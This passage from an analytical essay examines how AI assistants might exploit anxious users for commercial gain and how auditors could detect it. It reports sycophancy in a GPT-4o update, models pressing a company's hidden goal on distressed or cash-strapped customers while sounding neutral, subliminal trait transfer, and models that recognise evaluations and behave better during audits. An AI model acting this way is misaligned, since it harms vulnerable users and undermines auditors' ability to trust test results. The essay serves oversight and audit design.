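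Under this scheme, the question about Friday would be rewarded for the overseer's approval, not for the sale. A debt adviser acting as overseer might approve of the question if it led to a plan for the payment. A sales manager might approve of it for the wrong reason, because it could lead to a sale. The method limits what the agent can discover by trial and error, but it does not change the overseer's motives.

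It also does not stop exploitation within a single message. *MONA* presents the method as a trade-off that reduces multi-step gaming of the reward but leaves the single-step kind, which should be easier to fix. If one reply both notices fear and recommends a lender, and *rᴵ* includes commission, the model will learn to write that reply. A provider would also have to remove revenue from *rᴵ*.

### Written rules against serving the company

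Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and train the models to follow the document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then from the developer whose application uses the model, then from the user, and finally defaults that context can override. OpenAI has publicly committed not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation in any deployment.

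A lender that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models is a developer, so its instructions outrank the borrower's unless the lender's instructions break a higher rule. Some of OpenAI's commitments cover only its own consumer products. For instance, it promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, which would rule out a hidden instruction to favour a lender. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow these principles but does not require it.

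OpenAI acknowledges that its models may not always follow the document. Training may lag behind a new rule or teach something that contradicts it. Real conversations include situations that training never covered, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The company publishes a set of test scenarios to measure how closely its models follow the document. The document covers only the model, so a rule about replies doesn't constrain the software that picks advertisements.

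OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), OpenAI now instructs the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear, and admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of authority fundamentally the same. He quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people where they most need it.

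The new version also has several pages on using what the model knows about a user. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to the user's history and, where possible, work it in silently or naturally. This makes conversation smoother, but it also gives users fewer chances to notice which inference shaped an answer.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the new Spec has widened the difference. A model with good character might refuse to exploit a borrower even when no rule anticipated that kind of exploitation. But an auditor can more easily test whether a model follows a specific rule, because it is clear what would count as breaking it.

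### How the April 2025 update got through

The GPT-4o update shows that a written rule can do little when training rewards the behavior the rule discourages. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update, but ChatGPT still became more sycophantic.

OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, a fuller account published on May 2, added that besides introducing a reward based on users' ratings, the update was meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

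The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but no test used in release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas in this case the users were the people at risk. The expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

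OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. This was a useful stopgap, but OpenAI still had to replace the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised to list known limitations with each update. These changes are sensible, and they affect which version is released as well as how models are trained.

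OpenAI's remedy for the reward itself is more doubtful. The company said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery, which people may enjoy at first and later regret. But when the reward arrives months later, the model has more time to increase it by changing the user. Someone who has come to depend on nightly reassurance may report being very satisfied. In the terms of the diagram, OpenAI would lengthen the path from the reply through the user's later state to the reward, which is the path that Farquhar and colleagues want to cut. *MONA*'s single-step approval would have helped only if the overseer had been someone other than the user whom the model was flattering, since a thumbs-up already rewards a single reply.

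### Choosing a version by retention

A company can keep every commercial quantity out of the reward and still use one to choose which model to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe such a choice in the New York Times story *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes the passage. From many candidate updates, OpenAI picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off.

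The Decoder, summarising the same reporting, says daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only ratings, preferences and "usage patterns", which could include return rates.

Choosing the model version with the best retention optimises for retention, even if retention is never used in training. If five candidates vary at random in how well they retain users, the best will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If retention also has a correlation of 0.5 with a habit of soothing people who need harder advice, the chosen version will average 0.58 standard deviations more soothing than a typical candidate. The correlation is invented, but OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Five such choices, each starting from the previous winner, would add up to an average shift of 2.9 standard deviations.

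Choosing among candidate versions of a model has a weak effect compared with reinforcement learning. A choice among five versions carries at most 2.3 bits of information, whereas a training run adjusts the weights many times. But the company makes this choice after it has finished correcting the reward, and the choice acts on whatever differences remain between the candidates.

The recommender simulation included the same kind of choice. Every ten steps, the best-performing systems replaced the worst, and Farquhar and colleagues applied their path-specific objective to the score used for that replacement. A company could roughly imitate this by having people who had used neither version compare the two versions' answers. Their preferences would not reflect any dependence a version had created, although these people might still like flattery. It would be simpler to leave retention out of the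 decision, or to use it only to reject a version that drives people away.

### Traits that survive filtering

Suppose a provider trains a separate sales model for revenue and wants to use some of its output to train the assistant. A finding called *subliminal learning* suggests that the assistant may pick up the sales model's tendencies even if the provider first removes everything about products, sponsors or users' moods from that output.

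*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiments, which Cloud and others published separately from the work on gradient routing, in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes took on the obsession, even answering "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it.

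The effect depends on the two models being related, and a simple approximation suggests why. Let the assistant have weights *θ*, and let the sales model be a copy that training has shifted to *θ + δ*. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly *Jδ*, where *J* measures how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step towards the sales model's output moves the assistant's weights by *ηJᵀJδ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between that movement and *δ* is

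η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. So imitating the sales model on any subject, even number sequences, tends to pull the assistant towards it in other respects too. Two models with different starting weights have no shared *δ*, and the argument fails.

It is uncertain how much this would matter in practice. Liking cats is a simple trait, whereas pitching only to anxious people is a conditional one that may not transfer as easily. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. If that is right, a provider that retrains all the weights may face less risk. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models, and the results for GPT-4o are harder to explain.

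Filtering data by its content would not keep the trait out here, because the content shows no sign of it. A safer rule would track where the data came from, as information-flow labels do. Anything a sales model wrote, including number sequences, would carry that model's label and could not be used to train the assistant. The rule would need to cover other models too. OpenAI says in its account of its training that the ideal responses it uses for fine-tuning come from people or from existing models. If one of those models was selected because it retained users, its successor could learn the same habits from examples that a reviewer would find harmless.

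## Testing whether a barrier holds

An auditor can test directly whether a model exploits anxious users by comparing how the system treats different people. A reviewer could miss this habit even after reading all of the provider's training data.

### The paired test

In a *paired test*, the auditor sends the same request from users who differ only in the state the system is likely to infer. For the loan question, one version might add "I feel sick about this" and the other "I'm just planning ahead", with the same balances, deadline and time of day. The auditor then compares the recommendations, prices, advertisements and *upsells* (offers of something more expensive) that each version receives.

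Models vary their answers from run to run, so a few conversations prove little. Suppose an assistant upsells to 20% of calm users and 25% of anxious ones. The number of conversations the auditor needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The answer is about 1,090 conversations per group. A gap of 2.5 points would take about 4,200.

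Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. With groups of that size, an auditor could reliably detect an increase from a rate of 20% only if the rate reached about 38%. A test of this size could catch the largest gaps they found, but would usually miss the five-point gap in this example.

Finding no difference between the groups only limits how large the effect can be, as with the currency dealers in the shekel study. If both groups of 1,090 had a 20% upsell rate, the true difference could still be about 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The auditor also needs many different scenarios, because sending one message 1,090 times shows only how the model answers that message.

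Mistakes in the auditor's own software can distort results more than chance does. *Just Ask for a Table* used a second model to judge replies and at first set its output limit too low. Some judges used the whole limit on reasoning and returned no verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. In another test, the judge found the word "sponsor" in the assistant's private reasoning and concluded that the assistant had told the user about the sponsorship. Measured concealment was then 3% instead of about 96%. An auditor should therefore publish the code and the raw replies along with the rates.

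Researchers already run paired tests of advertisements without a platform's help. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes six automated TikTok accounts that differed in age group and interests. Because some subjects are common in everyone's feed, the researchers allowed for advertisements that would have matched an account's interests anyway. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used cheap and expensive devices as a proxy for income. Its two paired studies recorded 24,255 advertisements among 80,169 videos. Paired tests would also work for ChatGPT's advertisements.

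### Separating help from exploitation

A good adviser answers a worried person differently from a calm one, so a difference between anxious and calm users doesn't by itself show exploitation. To tell help from exploitation, the auditor also has to vary the commercial incentive, which gives four conditions: calm or anxious users, with or without a commission for the provider. The invented rates below show how often two assistants recommend a paid budgeting service.

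| | No commission, calm | No commission, anxious | Commission, calm | Commission, anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Assistant B | 20% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

The measure of exploitation is the *interaction*, or how much more the commission changes the treatment of anxious users than of calm ones:

I = (anxious with − anxious without) − (calm with − calm without).

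For Assistant A, the interaction is (30 − 25) − (25 − 20) = 0. It recommends the service more often to anxious people than to others, with or without a commission. For Assistant B, the interaction is (25 − 10) − (25 − 20) = 10 points. Without a commission, it recommends the service less often to anxious people than to others, but with one it recommends the service equally often to both groups. A paired test run only with the commission in place would have flagged Assistant A and passed Assistant B.

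An interaction of zero shows only that Assistant A doesn't push the service harder on anxious people than on others. The commission still influences it, by making it push the service on everyone. The test also needs a large sample, because detecting a five-point interaction at these rates takes about 2,100 conversations in each of the four conditions, or 8,400 in all.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, ran such a test on 15 models. They first gave each model no commercial goal and had it choose 20 times between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 airline voucher. If the model clearly preferred one, they named the other in the system prompt as the company's goal. Customers then wrote either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now". Other pairs of messages covered distress, lack of knowledge and having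 nobody to ask. A reply counted as exploitative if any sentence used the customer's situation to press for the company's option.

Across nine open-source models, the interaction was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for distressed ones. For the newest Gemini model tested, it was 21.6 and 19.4 points, respectively. Customers who admitted knowing little fared slightly better than those who claimed to know a lot. When the prompt told the open-source models to hide the goal and sound neutral, they pushed the goal in 26.2% of replies, down from 54.1%. The interaction hardly changed for customers short of money, at 10.2 points, but disappeared for distressed ones.

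Two OpenAI models did much better. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the company's goal in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instruction, and GPT-5.4 mini had a negative interaction for money worries. A model can therefore have information that a customer is short of money without using it as a sales argument.

These were single replies to invented customers, and nobody measured what a real person would have bought. The researchers could also switch the incentive on and off because it was a sentence in the prompt. If training on revenue has put the incentive into the weights, the comparison needs a second model trained the same way but without the revenue reward, which only the provider can make. Outsiders could compare ChatGPT's free plan with its ad-free ones, but a difference might only mean that the plans use different models.

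### Influence before the recommendation

An auditor who compares only final recommendations can miss what led to them. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, one model asked a simulated shopper a question, and a separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, chose between two products. When the researcher told the first model to ask about the sponsor's strong point but not its rival's, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would benefit, had no effect.

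In one example, the assistant asked two shoppers whether comfort or battery life mattered more in headphones. Both said comfort and got the same recommendation, although one cared most about a feature the question had left out. A judge model found all 20 of the one-sided conversations it checked consistent with the visible evidence. The study was small and entirely simulated, but it gives auditors a good reason to compare the assistant's questions as well as its answers.

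The auditor should measure wording separately. In the e-book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a chatbot instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and wrote 67 more words about them. When a chatbot only placed sponsored books first, it described all the books alike, so the auditor also has to record the order of the options to detect this simpler form of promotion.

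### Tuch's proposal for banks

*Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls* (Tuch, 2014) proposes looking for failed barriers in banks' trading results, because a bank can't rerun a merger with an adviser who knows nothing about it. A regulator would calculate a bank's return on shares about which it held a client's secrets, adjust that return for market-wide movements, and compare the result with three benchmarks.

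The bank's return on its other shares shows whether its traders are skilful in general. Comparable firms' returns on the same shares show whether those shares were easy to profit from. The bank's own return on the same shares, at times when it held no secrets, tests whether its profits came from coincidence or from a particular skill at trading those shares. If the bank made money when it held secrets but all three benchmarks are close to zero, a leak is the only plausible explanation left.

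Tuch would make banks publish these figures, so that clients could punish a bank that leaks information by leaving. Regulators could fine a bank that failed to rebut the inference. He notes that courts already accept statistics as evidence of systematic discrimination in employment. His method can't show what happened in a particular deal, and it works only where outsiders know that the bank held a secret. He also expects rival statisticians to dispute the results and banks to do some gaming of the figures.

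For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a trading return is probably what the provider earns from each conversation, or what advertisers pay for a click. If lenders pay more per click in conversations where people sound desperate, that looks like an abnormal return, but it doesn't prove that anyone exploited the inference, because desperate people may take out more loans whoever advises them. The best benchmark would be revenue from equally desperate people whose advertisements the system had chosen using only the conversation's broad topic.

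None of this is public, so nobody outside the company knows how much it earned from, say, a late-night conversation about debt. Somebody would also have to label which conversations were desperate, which raises the same problem as the filter for vulnerable users.

### What outsiders can't see in the answers

Outsiders can at least examine the text of conversations. Jiang and colleagues trained software to distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. It was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. It missed more exploitation in replies to vulnerable customers than in replies to the comparison group, perhaps because comforting someone and pressuring them involve many of the same words.

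Finding out who was responsible was much harder. When the company had told the model to hide its goal, the software could barely tell a push the company had ordered from one the model had made unprompted. It scored between 53% and 61%, where guessing would score 50%. Training it on examples of hidden goals raised its score on the closed-source models from 53% to 84%. The researchers suggest that platforms could instead require businesses to register their chatbots' commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

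A register would list goals that a company sets in words, but a goal learned in training may not appear in any instruction. To find it, an auditor would need access to the company's records and systems:

| Hidden from outsiders | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Permission to run chosen replies through every reward signal |
| Training data | Samples, and records of where each dataset came from |
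| Version choices | A/B test results and the reasons for each release, including for versions the company rejected |
| Advertising | Logs of the candidates, predicted clicks, prices, winners and withheld advertisements |
| Staff | Logs of who opened conversations |

Access to the rewards may be the most worthwhile kind to give an auditor, because it can reveal a response incentive before the model has acted on it. The auditor could write a soothing pitch and a piece of plain advice, try both as replies to a calm message and to an anxious one, and see which gets the higher reward in each case. This test doesn't require real users' conversations or reveal the model's weights.

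### Existing powers and new proposals

European law now applies to some of these records. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its advertisements and give data to approved researchers. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* adds that the Commission gains direct powers to investigate the relevant systems.

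The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Someone who asks about loans may get an answer without any web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must also assess, but the question is open.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the rules for researchers. Its examples of data they may request include ad targeting, cost per click and A/B test results, which would cover much of the data needed for Tuch's method and part of the record of version choices. The examples don't mention rewards or training data, but the list is not exhaustive. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. Commercial grounds don't automatically entitle a company to refuse a request, but it can ask for stricter conditions, such as a secure system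 that the data never leaves. Officials and platforms were still preparing the first requests in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), so there is little experience with these rules.

Audits under the Act so far suggest that auditors may check the wrong thing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how auditors tested the ban on advertisements based on sensitive profiling. YouTube's auditors relied on the fact that advertisers have no option to select sensitive categories. TikTok's auditors tested whether the platform's software blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords. Neither check would catch a system that learned from clicks to show lenders' advertisements to frightened people, because no advertiser would have requested that targeting.

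The United States has no comparable rule for chatbots. The FTC can impose outside assessments, but it imposed those on Facebook and Twitter when settling cases against the companies.

Recent proposals for auditing AI companies go further than either system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for giving auditors access to logs, records of decisions, the staff who made those decisions, and enough computing power to rerun tests, under agreements that limit how auditors may use what they learn. It also suggests sampling logs at random and paying rewards to whistleblowers. The paper addresses safety and security, but an auditor could use the same access to find out why a company preferred one version of its assistant to another.

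*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats the three resources in its title as partly interchangeable. If a company won't give an auditor access to its model, the auditor might accept more data or computing power instead. That works for the paired test, where more conversations give a more precise answer, but it works badly for rewards and release decisions, because an auditor can't learn why a manager chose a version from any number of conversations.

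### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell an audit from a real customer might behave well only during the audit. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Later models probably do better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could also distinguish tests from real use based on the activations of all six models examined.

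A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

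A model's ability to recognize tests weakens a clean result more than a bad one. Suppose the true interaction is five points, but the model recognizes 60% of the test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will measure only two points, and will need about 12,800 conversations in each condition to detect the interaction reliably, instead of 2,100. Behaving well in suspected tests would not create a false sign of exploitation, so an auditor who still finds an interaction can take it seriously.

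An auditor with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its activations so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes an experiment in which researchers did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test.

Better still, the provider could skip the staged test and remove the commercial incentive for a random 1% of real users, for example by showing them no advertisements or giving them a version trained without revenue rewards. Software would classify everyone's first message as calm or anxious, before any commercial content could affect it, and the provider would compare the two groups as before. The model would have no staged test to recognise, because the people and their problems would be real. ChatGPT reportedly earns $1 billion a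 year from advertising, so withholding advertisements from 1% of its users would cost about $10 million a year.

### Who should have to prove it

If outsiders have to prove exploitation, most barriers will never be seriously challenged. A borrower sees only one conversation and can't compare it with how the model would have treated a calmer borrower in the same position. Even a well-funded researcher can't retrain someone else's model without a particular reward. The provider holds the evidence, which is a reason to place the burden of proof on the provider, as *Kastigar* placed it on prosecutors.

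Providers can fairly object to the cost, since testing four states in 12 subjects, with 8,400 conversations for each combination, takes about 400,000 conversations per release. A large provider could still afford it, given that Jiang and colleagues, a team of four at two universities, collected 619,600 replies. A small business that runs a chatbot on someone else's model might not be able to, and could reasonably rely on the model maker's tests and a register of its own instructions.

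False alarms are a more serious objection. With 48 separate tests at the 5% level, an innocent provider would fail two or three by chance. A failed test should therefore be repeated with new scenarios, and the provider should be penalized only if it fails again and can't explain the result. Tuch's scheme similarly lets a bank rebut the inference before it pays a fine.

Companies and auditors also have good reasons for secrecy. Logs contain some of the most private things people have written. A published reward function would help competitors, and details of the filter for vulnerable users would help a predatory lender get around it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that outsiders can use even ordinary paid access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Auditors need to keep their test messages secret because a provider that knows them in advance can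 train the model to pass.

These are good reasons to keep the materials secret, but not the results. An auditor could work inside the provider's systems, choose the scenarios without telling the provider, and publish only the interaction and its margin of error. The provider would have to keep its logs and a comparison version for a fixed period. If it had deleted them by the time an outsider's paired test raised a suspicion, the regulator should treat the missing evidence as a failure of the barrier.
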